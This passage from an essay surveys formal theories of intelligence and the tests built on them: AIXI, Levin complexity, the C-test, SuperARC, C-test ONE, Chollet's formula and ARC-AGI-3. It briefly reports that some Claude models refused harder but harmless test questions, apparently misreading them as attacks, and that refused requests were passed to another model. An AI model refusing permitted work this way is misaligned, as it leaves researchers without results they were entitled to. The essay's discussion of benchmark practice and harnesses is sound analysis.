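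On this view, training data could partly replace the choice of reference machine. Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. Someone still has to decide which sources are interesting, but the data might help with dogmatic beliefs because it could show what happened to others who took actions that the agent would avoid.

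### An agent outside its world

AIXI's definition also assumes a strict boundary between the agent and its environment, so that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. A real system runs on a computer that is part of the world and that the system's own actions might damage.

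AIXI can't exactly model another AIXI, because its hypotheses are computable environments and AIXI is incomputable. If two AIXIs play a game against each other, each faces an environment outside its hypothesis class, so the usual guarantees don't apply.

An obvious repair is for the agent to use Solomonoff's prior to predict the whole history, including its own actions, as a single sequence. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter examine whether it does. They consider an environment that repeats the agent's last action, a pattern any person would soon notice. They prove that there is a sequence of actions for which this predictor never becomes reliably confident of the next percept, and the total probability it gives to the environment's replies falls towards zero. AIXI's usual mixture of environments doesn't have this problem, because it gives the repeating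 environment a fixed weight, whatever the actions are.

The failure occurs partly because Solomonoff's prior leaves some probability unassigned. With his rescaling, the combined predictor learns every deterministic environment, even when an opponent chooses the actions. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments with randomness. The original failure may never occur in practice, since it requires an incomputable sequence of actions that the agent might never choose.

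A more developed approach uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same device. It can answer at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. If the environments on the list can consult the oracle, they can contain agents that also consult it. The list then includes the true environment, a condition called a grain of truth, even when that environment contains other agents of the same kind. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses this to show that players who use Thompson sampling approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing strategy alone, even if they don't know the rules of the game at the start. A program can approximate such an oracle with guesses that eventually settle, but the resulting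 agents still have unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter consider the main limitation.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine reflective oracles with self-prediction. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a universe that describes both the agent's surroundings and its own behaviour. The agent learns about itself by observing its own actions, and this can change what it expects other agents to do.

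Whether an agent treats its own choice as separate from the world affects how it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. In one version of the game, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Defecting earns 2 more if the copy cooperates and 1 more if the copy defects, so an agent that treats its choice as separate from the world will defect. Meulemans and colleagues' agent treats its choice as evidence about what the copy will do. If it thinks the copy will make the same choice with probability p, it expects 3p from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

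Philosophers call this evidential reasoning, and it is controversial because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for agents that really are alike, and that a preference for simple universes leads to it. Describing two identical 1,000-bit agents takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated agents of that length takes about 2,000. The universal prior therefore gives more weight to universes in which other agents resemble this one.

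The framework of Meulemans and colleagues lets an agent model others like itself, which AIXI could not do. The agent's behaviour still depends on the prior, since program lengths determine how much it expects other agents to resemble it. They prove that such agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs. The definition allows those beliefs to be false about actions the agent never takes. An agent convinced from the start that cooperating would ruin it could apparently remain in such an equilibrium, for the same reason that AIXI never pressed the right button.

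## Tests whose difficulty is computed in bits

Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, so a practical test needs a measure of difficulty that a computer can calculate. The main candidate is Levin complexity, Kt, which goes back to a 1973 paper by Leonid Levin and adds a term for running time to the length of a program.

### Levin search

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, finding the rule behind a sequence may be hard, but anyone can check a proposed rule by running it and comparing the output. Levin search attacks such problems by trying every program and giving shorter ones more time. In round k, it runs each program of length L for 2^(k–L) steps. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps, or 2^10, therefore finishes in round 30. By the Kraft inequality, round k takes at most 2^k steps in total, or about a billion for round 30.

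The Levin complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = min (|p| + log2 t(p)),

over all programs p that output x, where t(p) is the number of steps p takes. The program above gives 20 + 10 = 30. An extra bit of length raises this to 31, and so does twice the running time. Either way the search takes twice as long. If a 12-bit program printed the same string after 2^20 steps, about a million, its total would be 32, so the longer but faster program would still determine the string's Kt.

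Kt is computable. Once the search has found a program with a total of 30, only finitely many programs could have a lower total, and each has a limited number of steps in which to achieve it, so there is no need to wait for a program that may never stop. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) calls Kt a popular way round the incomputability of K.

However, Kt needs a stronger assumption about reference machines than Kolmogorov complexity does. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that the invariance theorem holds for Kt only if universal machines can simulate each other in linear time. A simulation that takes eight times as long adds 3 bits. One that squares the running time doubles the time term, so no constant limits the difference between the Kt values on the two machines.

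### The C-test

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built the C-test (C for comprehension) on this basis in 1998. People taking the test continue series of letters. A short program in a very small programming language generates each series, and the shortest program that a search finds for the series determines its difficulty.

Every test of this kind has to deal with the fact that any continuation of a series fits some rule. The C-test accepts a series only if no program of similar length fits the letters shown and then continues differently. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, calls this property unquestionability and gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that lacks it. One short program prints the nth letter of the alphabet n times, so its next letter is c. Another prints a once and every later letter twice, so its next letter is d. The two programs are about equally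 long, so the C-test rejects the series. Adding another c would rule out the second program, and the longer series could then qualify if no other short program fit it and continued differently from the first. The series a, b, c, a qualifies at a low difficulty because every short program that fits it continues with b.

An ordinary IQ test relies on its author's sense of which answer is obvious. The C-test instead compares program lengths, although those lengths still depend on the programming language. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* reports that researchers tested people with C-test problems. In 2007, Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test.

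Series problems may not measure the same thing in machines as in people. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a 2003 experiment in which simple programs written by Sanghi and Dowe scored about as well on IQ tests as a person would. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* reports a different criticism of the C-test, that it is static because the test-taker only watches a series and never does anything that changes what comes next.

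### Tests in which the agent acts

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive alternative, the anytime test. It places an agent in a series of small environments that give rewards, makes them harder as the agent succeeds, and adjusts the time allowed to suit the agent's speed. The examiner can stop the test at any time and get a score, which is more reliable the longer the test has run. The proposal described the test's design but did not include an experiment.

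Legg and Joel Veness borrowed some of its ideas a year later for AIQ, the algorithmic intelligence quotient, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. AIQ estimates the Legg–Hutter score without calculating K for any environment. It samples environments by generating programs from random bits, as in Solomonoff's prior, so a plain average of the agent's rewards is already weighted correctly.

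In all of Legg and Veness's tests, the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. They used only one reference machine, but it was the first they tried, which gave them some hope that they hadn't just made a lucky choice. They also say that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct, only that an approximation of the theory behaves as expected.

The objection that simple environments dominate the score still applies when environments are sampled. A particular 30-bit program comes up about once in a billion samples, so a test of practical size consists almost entirely of very simple environments. AIQ can rank basic learning algorithms, but it is less clear that it could distinguish two systems that both handle all of those environments easily.

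### SuperARC

In 2026, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues returned to sequences with *SuperARC*, a test meant not to depend on human knowledge. To estimate complexity, they run a very large set of tiny programs and count how often each short string comes out, treating the most frequent strings as the simplest. They cut longer strings into blocks and add up the complexities of the different blocks, plus the logarithm of the number of times each one appears. So a block that appears eight times adds its own complexity once, plus 3 bits. The method can miss patterns that cross the boundary between two blocks.

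In one task, time-series forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a simple recursive rule, the best model, Lag-Llama, was right 70 per cent of the time, while two others barely reached the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In other tasks, chatbots wrote formulas or programs to reproduce sequences of whole numbers. Their accuracy fell as the sequences became more complex, and most of the correct programs simply printed the sequence.

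For the main score, a chatbot had to give a formula for each of 100 short binary sequences. A correct formula that captures a pattern earns full credit, one that only lists the positions of the 1s earns a tenth, and a plain copy of the sequence earns a hundredth. The score also multiplies the credit for each type of answer by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well that type compresses the sequence. The table shows some of the results.

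| Model | Pattern | Positions of the 1s | Copy | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

GPT-4.5 had the highest score of any language model. Many newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, scored zero, as GPT-5.2 did. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests based on human questions. They give their own method a perfect score of 1, which they say is "by design", so the score isn't evidence that the method would do well on a test set by someone else.

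The decline between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4.5 earned its whole score by listing positions, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard as a kind of copying, so it had shown no pattern-finding ability for a later model to lose. A model that copies every sequence also scores higher than one that attempts a real formula each time and fails. None of GPT-5.2's formulas reproduced the sequence, but it ranked below DeepSeek partly because the two models interpreted the request differently.

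Hernández-Orallo criticises SuperARC for using a fixed, mostly binary collection of sequences and for not requiring them to be unquestionable, so several continuations of a sequence may be equally reasonable. He isn't surprised that models mostly print the sequence in such a narrow setting. For a very short binary string, a print statement may well be the shortest program in an ordinary language, in which case a model that prints the string has compressed it as far as possible.

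He also objects that SuperARC treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination. The chatbots scored higher on sequences of whole numbers, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attributed this to memory of well-known sequences and left those sequences out of the main score. Hector Zenil, who led the SuperARC team, explains its aim in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). He says most tests require a system to behave like a person, and human intelligence isn't necessarily the highest form. He says he now finds the case for pattern matching and more data stronger than he did at first, but thinks recent mathematical successes came from language models working with symbolic tools.

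### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo's new test, C-test ONE, builds cultural knowledge into the reference machine by using a language model. Its programs are prompts in ordinary English, so "the days of the week" is a short program, whereas a program in the minimal language of the 1998 test has to spell out the days to print them.

The length of a program is its code length under the model, –Σ log2 P(token | earlier tokens). A vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely tokens would make each token cost about 17 bits, but a predictable phrase costs much less. The running time is the number of tokens that the model generates while it works out the answer. The difficulty of a question is then

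(bits in the shortest hint, given the terms shown) + log2 (tokens used).

If the model can continue 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 without help, the hint is empty and only the second term remains.

The commercial model Gemini 3.6 Flash produces the questions by writing rules that combine a requested number of known lists with a requested number of operations. It also writes shorter versions of each rule, and rival rules that fit the first few terms but not the later ones. The smaller reference model calculates how many bits each rule takes. A rival disqualifies the question if it takes no more bits than the true rule plus the shortest exception clause, such as "and then something else". With Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, that clause takes 20.6 bits. If a rival's total is too close to the true rule's, the examiner shows more terms.

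One question interleaves Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week, beginning with 1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour and Tuesday. The full rule takes 131.5 bits to describe. After five terms, a rule that just repeats those terms takes 138.9 bits, which is too close to the full rule's length. After 13 terms, no rival is within the limit. In the last step, certification, the reference model, Qwen3-14B, has to continue the sequence from the terms shown and a hint. These terms are enough to infer the cycles of stars and days, but they include only four tastes. With the hint "basic tastes", the model went back to sweet after the fourth taste instead of giving a fifth. With "5 basic tastes", a hint of 31.6 bits, it continued correctly for 20 terms and used 1,184 tokens, which adds 10.2 bits. The question's difficulty is therefore 41.8 bits.

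This procedure lets a weak model set questions for much stronger ones. Qwen3-14B couldn't have answered the question without the hint, but could follow the hint and confirm the answer. The computed difficulty is an upper bound, because an untried hint of fewer bits might also have worked.

### What the test found

The pipeline produced 151 questions, of which 107 had rules that ran consistently. Qwen3-14B classified 71 of those as unquestionable and certified 51. Hernández-Orallo gave the questions to twelve language models, from Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model had three attempts at the next five terms, and an attempt counted only if all five were right.

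Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of –0.79 over the 51 certified questions. The 95 per cent interval runs from –0.87 to –0.67, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. For the ten models in both the test and the index, the rank correlation between ability and index score is +0.76. This suggests that the test measures something other benchmarks also measure, though ten models are too few for a precise estimate.

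Much simpler measures do nearly as well. The number of characters in the original description of the rule correlates with success at –0.68, and leaving out running time changes the correlation only from –0.79 to –0.78. Hernández-Orallo's statistical tests can't distinguish his measure from most of the other complexity measures he tried. He keeps the time term for theoretical reasons, and expects it to matter more in tasks that need far more computation. With the other two reference models, which certified fewer questions, the correlations are –0.72 and –0.53.

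The bits also don't measure how much work a model does. A curve fitted to GPT-5.6 Sol's results puts its accuracy at about two thirds at 129 bits. At that level, a Levin search guided by Qwen3-14B's probabilities could need about 2^129 steps, far more than any computer could perform, while GPT-5.6 Sol had a limit of 16,000 tokens, or about 2^14. Stronger models evidently have a much better way to find rules than trying hints in order of increasing bits. Each extra bit doubles the work for the search, but nobody has shown that it doubles the work for a language model.

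Above 190 bits, GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls below one third. Hernández-Orallo calls this region its "supra-intelligence window", where the test could still measure stronger models. Only ten questions lie there, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 27 per cent of its attempts at them right. None of the six strongest models solved seven of the ten in most attempts.

Results for some Claude models are also hard to interpret at this level. These models often refused the harder questions, possibly because their safety filters misclassified the cryptic text as an attack. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass refused requests to another model. He estimates that this other model gave about two fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1. Treating missing answers as missing data instead of wrong answers does not change the main correlation.

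One of the hardest questions, at 303 bits, cycles through the coloured balls in snooker and attaches a number to each. To get the number, one multiplies the position in the sequence by the ball's value, squares the result, adds up its digits, adds the position, reverses the digits, and halves the answer if it is even. None of the 36 attempts was correct, although most continued the colours properly. The measure counts each bit of information in an arbitrary arithmetic rule the same as one in a scientific law, so a model could score higher on the hardest questions by getting better at working out contrived rules.

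The number of terms shown can also make a question easier than its rating implies. Another question is rated at 201 bits, but the models were given 60 terms and could have answered it using the repetition of each block of eight, without finding the rule.

### Human culture in the machine

When the reference is a language model, the test's questions make sense to people and its notion of simplicity is close to theirs. Using one also answers the complaint that nobody would naturally choose a particular toy computer. The three reference models Hernández-Orallo tried rank the twelve test-takers in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Their scales differ mainly by a constant factor. For example, abilities are about 1.46 times as large under Qwen3-8B as under the larger Qwen3-14B.

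The models' difficulty ratings agree less on individual questions. One sequence reverses the names of the months, keeps three letters of each and adds a number, giving yra1, yra2, hcr3 and so on. Qwen3-14B could continue it from the hint "Month names reversed", and its rating was 50 bits. Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning needed the whole rule, and their ratings were 114 and 128 bits.

The invariance theorem doesn't help compare such a machine with a toy computer, because the difference it allows between their ratings is far larger than the ratings themselves. To run Qwen3-14B's programs, the toy computer would need a copy of the model's weights, which take up more than 50 billion bits even in the compressed form that Hernández-Orallo used. The hardest certified questions are rated below 400 bits. The agreement between his three machines is better evidence, but all three are language models that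 learned from human text, so we can't tell from them how a machine without that background would rank the test-takers.

The correct answer to the question about tastes depends on counting umami as the fifth basic taste. Two of the rival rules that Gemini wrote use the four classic Western tastes and the six of Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. The test rejected both because they took too many bits, but a model that had learned mostly from Ayurvedic texts could assign different bit counts. Hernández-Orallo accepts that his questions are in English and mostly reflect Western culture. He suggests changing the models to suit other languages and cultures, which would produce a family of tests, each relative to a culture.

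Difficulty ratings also partly reflect the reference machine that produced them. On 28 questions that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning had certified, each model's ratings predicted its own successes better than the other model's ratings did. The two sets of ratings predicted the twelve test-takers' successes about equally well. Hernández-Orallo therefore doesn't rank a reference machine on the test it helped to build.

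SuperARC avoids cultural knowledge, but choosing tiny programs also means choosing a reference machine. It is the better test of how a system handles patterns that no person has described. C-test ONE's definition of simplicity is more relevant for comparing systems that will work with people, as long as nobody presents its bits as independent of culture.

### From sequences to actions

A sequence test gives every candidate the same data, so it can't measure how well an agent chooses which data to collect. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concede that a system could do extremely well on SuperARC while lacking common sense, social intelligence or goal-directed behaviour.

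Finding rules is still part of acting well, because an agent that can't predict the results of its actions can't plan. A low score on sequences would therefore be informative about an agent that needs to discover new regularities, but a high score would be little evidence that it explores sensibly or can carry out a long plan.

Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step, and would measure the complexity of a game's solution, whereas the Legg–Hutter score uses the complexity of its description. The two can differ greatly. The rules of chess are short, but a program that plays chess well may be long or slow.

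Such a difficulty would be harder to calculate for a game than for a sequence. In C-test ONE, the hint's length depends on the terms the examiner shows, which are the same for everyone. In a game, what an agent has seen depends on what it has done, so two agents in the same game could need hints of different lengths. An agent that has already opened the right door may need no hint, while one still in the first room needs to be told which door to try.

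## Intelligence as efficiency of learning

A chess program can beat every human player because its designers gave it a library of openings, or because it has played millions of practice games. Its skill is therefore not much evidence that it could cope with a game nobody had prepared it for. A person's skill at chess is better evidence of this, because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must be good at learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that developers can give a machine almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore proposes measuring how much skill a system gains relative to the knowledge and data it uses.

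### Chollet's formula

Chollet distinguishes a learner, which has intelligence, from the programs it produces, which have only skill. An algorithm that trains a chess player is a learner, and the finished player is a skill program. The learner gets feedback on its responses to a series of training situations, then produces a final program that has to deal with new situations on its own.

For each task, the learner's score is roughly its skill times the difficulty of the generalisation, divided by its priors plus its experience. The full formula is

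I = average over tasks T of [ω_T θ_T Σ_C p_C · GD / (P + E)].

Here θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω_T is the value of reaching it. Each C is a course of training that brings the learner to that level, and p_C is the chance that the learner gets that course. A learner that reaches the level only half the time therefore loses about half its score.

The other three terms are ratios of program lengths. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and let K(S|y) be the number of bits needed to produce S given y.

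- Priors, P, are the share of S that the learner has before training, or (K(S) – K(S|learner)) / K(S).
- Experience, E, is the relevant new information that the training offers. Each step counts for the number of bits about S that its data would add to what the learner knows at that point. The sum over all steps is then divided by K(S).
- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is K(S|B, learner) / K(S), where B is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations. It is the share of S that is still missing from B and the untrained learner together.

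Chollet's formula for GD gives the share of S that B leaves unexplained, although he describes it in words as the share that B explains. The rest of his argument depends on the formula's version.

Suppose that S takes 1,000 bits and that two learners each start with 200 of them. A course of ten lessons contains the other 800, with 80 in each lesson. The quick learner absorbs everything the first time. The slow learner absorbs 8 bits from each lesson, so it must take the course ten times. Each lesson contains 80 bits that it lacks in the first round, 72 in the second, and 8 in the last. Chollet counts information again whenever a learner failed to absorb it earlier, so the total is 4,400 bits. Suppose also that B and the learner's initial knowledge leave 300 bits of S missing. The table adds a system that contains S from the start, and sets skill and value to 1.

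| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Ready-made solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons needed | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0 |

All three end up equally good at the task. The quick learner would keep its score even if it were given the other 90 lessons, because they contain nothing new to it.

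A learner also scores zero if B already handles the new situations. This scoring conflicts with the usual preference for short hypotheses, and Chollet defends it by arguing that the shortest summary of the past discards information that may become useful later. He imagines a program that has to label points on a line, given that –0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above 0", but this rule mislabels the next point, –0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

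The example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but the longer program would have been wrong instead if –0.1 had been false. A score of zero also seems harsh when B is hard to find. Kepler's laws kept predicting the planets' positions correctly, so discovering them might score zero under the formula.

The formula gives a number only after someone has chosen the tasks, the pass marks and the values. Chollet calls the values subjective, and suggests that a measure of human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks irrelevant to human experience. He assumes that the learner tries to produce skilled programs, and doesn't try to explain why it would. He also accepts that other definitions may be valid. The philosophical dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that the efficiency is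 one sign of it.

### How far ARC follows the formula

Chollet's paper also introduced the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, on which Liao and Gu later tested CompressARC. Nobody can calculate the terms of the formula, because K is incomputable, so Chollet tried to design the puzzles to hold those terms roughly constant. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, which limits experience. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people may have from birth, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Each puzzle has a new rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

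The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the benchmarks. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5 per cent. ARC-AGI-2, which requires more steps of reasoning, followed in 2025, and the best entry that year scored 24 per cent. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the foundation announced in December 2026 that an entry by Yi-Chia Chen had scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and won the first grand prize. Three other teams passed the 85 per cent threshold.

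Accuracy has clearly risen, but it is harder to tell how much of the rise came from more efficient learning. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the solutions that pass a check. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. In one of its tests, Gemini 3 correctly translated numbers into the colours that ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. By Chollet's formula, such extra practice lowers a system's intelligence unless its skill rises enough to compensate, but the benchmark measures only skill.

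### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then win.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time. Ten members of the public try each game, and the baseline *h* for a level is the upper median number of actions among those who finish it, for example the third best of five. A system that finishes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in this form, following the official scorer. If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are as follows.

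| Actions taken | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 8 | 115% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |

Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, finishing only the first three earns at most 40 per cent. The foundation squares the ratio to separate near-human play from clumsy play more sharply. It has also changed some of its scoring rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original version, in which the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and level scores were capped at 100 per cent.

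*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning. The two are related because a player who understands a game after a few moves will waste fewer of the rest. But actions don't all provide the same amount of information, and some only carry out a plan once the player knows the rules. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that unguided exploration is penalised quadratically. Thinking isn't penalised, so a system could spend a day on each move without losing any points.

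The table gives some of the foundation's official scores.

| Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At launch | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official test | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official test | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Provider Adapter harness | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

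A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. At maximum effort, this difference in memory raised Astra's score by 36 points and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $17,000. Astra could score 62.7 per cent by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, or by playing some games perfectly and failing others, so the score is not the percentage of games it won.

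The dispute over harnesses began with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the official test discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions, but Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. With both settings enabled, Sol scored 38.3 per cent. OpenAI calls this a tripling, so its starting figure was probably higher than the official 7.8 per cent, and the official score may not be directly comparable. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not software that contains knowledge about the benchmark.

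This distinction seems reasonable. A person taking the test remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so a fair comparison should let a machine do the same. But a harness that contains strategies for the games moves the designer's skill into the system's priors. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with a handmade one, but in another it scored 0 per cent either way.

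According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions on average, and that the foundation doesn't consider even a perfect score proof of AGI, because the games are closed and deterministic. The result is strong evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind in fewer moves than a typical person, but it doesn't show that Astra needed less information overall, since the score doesn't account for its training.

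According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the model could have practised on similar games. Its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the rules before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern is consistent with specialised practice, but it doesn't show what data Anthropic used.

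One can object that none of these tests depends on Chollet's formalism. The official scores do not include program lengths, priors or generalisation difficulties, whereas C-test ONE calculates its difficulties in bits. The foundation does use program length to check that its games are different enough. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Apart from this check, someone who rejected the theory could have designed the same benchmark by deciding to test people and machines on unfamiliar games.

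Chollet could reply that he values the framework mainly for the change of perspective, which has shaped the private games and the restrictions on harnesses. That would justify using the theory to guide test design, but not reading an ARC score as a value of the formula. CompressARC, for instance, trained only on the puzzle it was solving, so it might do better under the formula than a more accurate model with a vast amount of earlier practice.

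### What a limited observer can learn

Chollet's formula measures experience with Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores computing time. This is a problem when a system learns by computation, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules and the training algorithm are short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains very little information, even though it is large and plays better than any person. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

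Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, restate the definition in terms of minimum description length. Among the models that stay within a fixed budget, such as a limit on running time, they choose the model M that gives the data X the shortest two-part code, L(M) + L(X|M). Epiplexity is L(M) for the chosen model. The time-bounded entropy is L(X|M), the part of the data that an observer with this budget has to treat as noise.

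The table compares the measures for four kinds of data. In the Game of Life, the cells of a grid repeatedly switch on and off according to a few simple rules.

| Data | Kolmogorov complexity | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Low | Low | Low |
| A million coin tosses | High | High | Low |
| A million bits from a secure pseudorandom generator | Low | High | Low |
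| A long Game of Life from a simple start | Low | Some | Can be high |

A pseudorandom generator expands a short secret seed into a long sequence. An observer with unlimited computing power could find the seed and reproduce every bit, but an observer with realistic limits can't do better than guess. In the Game of Life, the unlimited observer could calculate every future grid exactly, while the limited observer does better to learn the patterns that emerge, such as small shapes that travel across the grid, and how they behave when they meet. The limited observer may therefore need a longer program than the one that generated the data.

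Finzi and colleagues identify three principles that hold for Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures but mislead people about limited observers. The first is that a deterministic process can't meaningfully increase information, which would make AlphaZero's training pointless. The second is that the order of the data doesn't matter, but language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse. Finzi and colleagues also find that some orderings lead a model to learn more structure and do better on new tasks, despite a worse training loss. The third is that a model trained to match a distribution can learn no more than what is in the process that generated that distribution, but the Game of Life is a counterexample.

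The second result is evidence against treating log loss as a complete measure of learning. A model can predict its training data better when the data is in one order, even though more of what it learns transfers elsewhere when the data is in another.

A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area under a model's loss curve and above its final loss. Suppose a model's loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first 400,000 tokens of a dataset and then stays there. The area is ½ × 2 × 400,000, or 400,000 bits. The area is zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small for a repeated phrase, because the loss falls almost at once. A more rigorous method adds up KL divergences between a teacher model and a student model.

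This estimate is useful for comparing datasets, but not for comparing learners. If a second model took 800,000 tokens to reach the same final loss, its area would be twice as large, even though it learned more slowly. Finzi and colleagues present epiplexity mainly as a guide to choosing training data, and use it to help explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. They warn that it doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. Estimating it requires choosing a computing budget and a class of models, and whether the structure it measures is useful depends on the task.

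### The weakest rule that works

Chollet's example of points on a line suggests that the shortest rule isn't always the best one to learn. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and argues that learners should prefer weak hypotheses instead of short ones. A weak hypothesis specifies little about any particular case, so it applies to many. The rules of chess are weak in this sense because they apply to every game, whereas a list of the moves in one game is specific to that game.

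In Bennett's formalism, the weakness of a set of rules is the number of tasks someone could complete with it. The learner chooses the weakest set that fits the examples it has seen. Suppose two sets fit. One takes 50 bits to write down and covers 20 tasks, while the other takes 80 bits and covers 200. A learner using MDL would choose the first, but Bennett's would choose the second because it is more likely to cover the next task.

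He intends this as a reply to the finding that AIXI's performance depends on the reference machine. He argues that AIXI interacts with the world only through an interpreter, so changing the interpreter changes what AIXI's programs mean. In his alternative, the agent's activity is part of the world's state, with no interpreter between them. The state is a set of simple declarative programs. He assumes that a physical machine can use only finitely many of these programs, so a computer can count the tasks that each set of rules covers.

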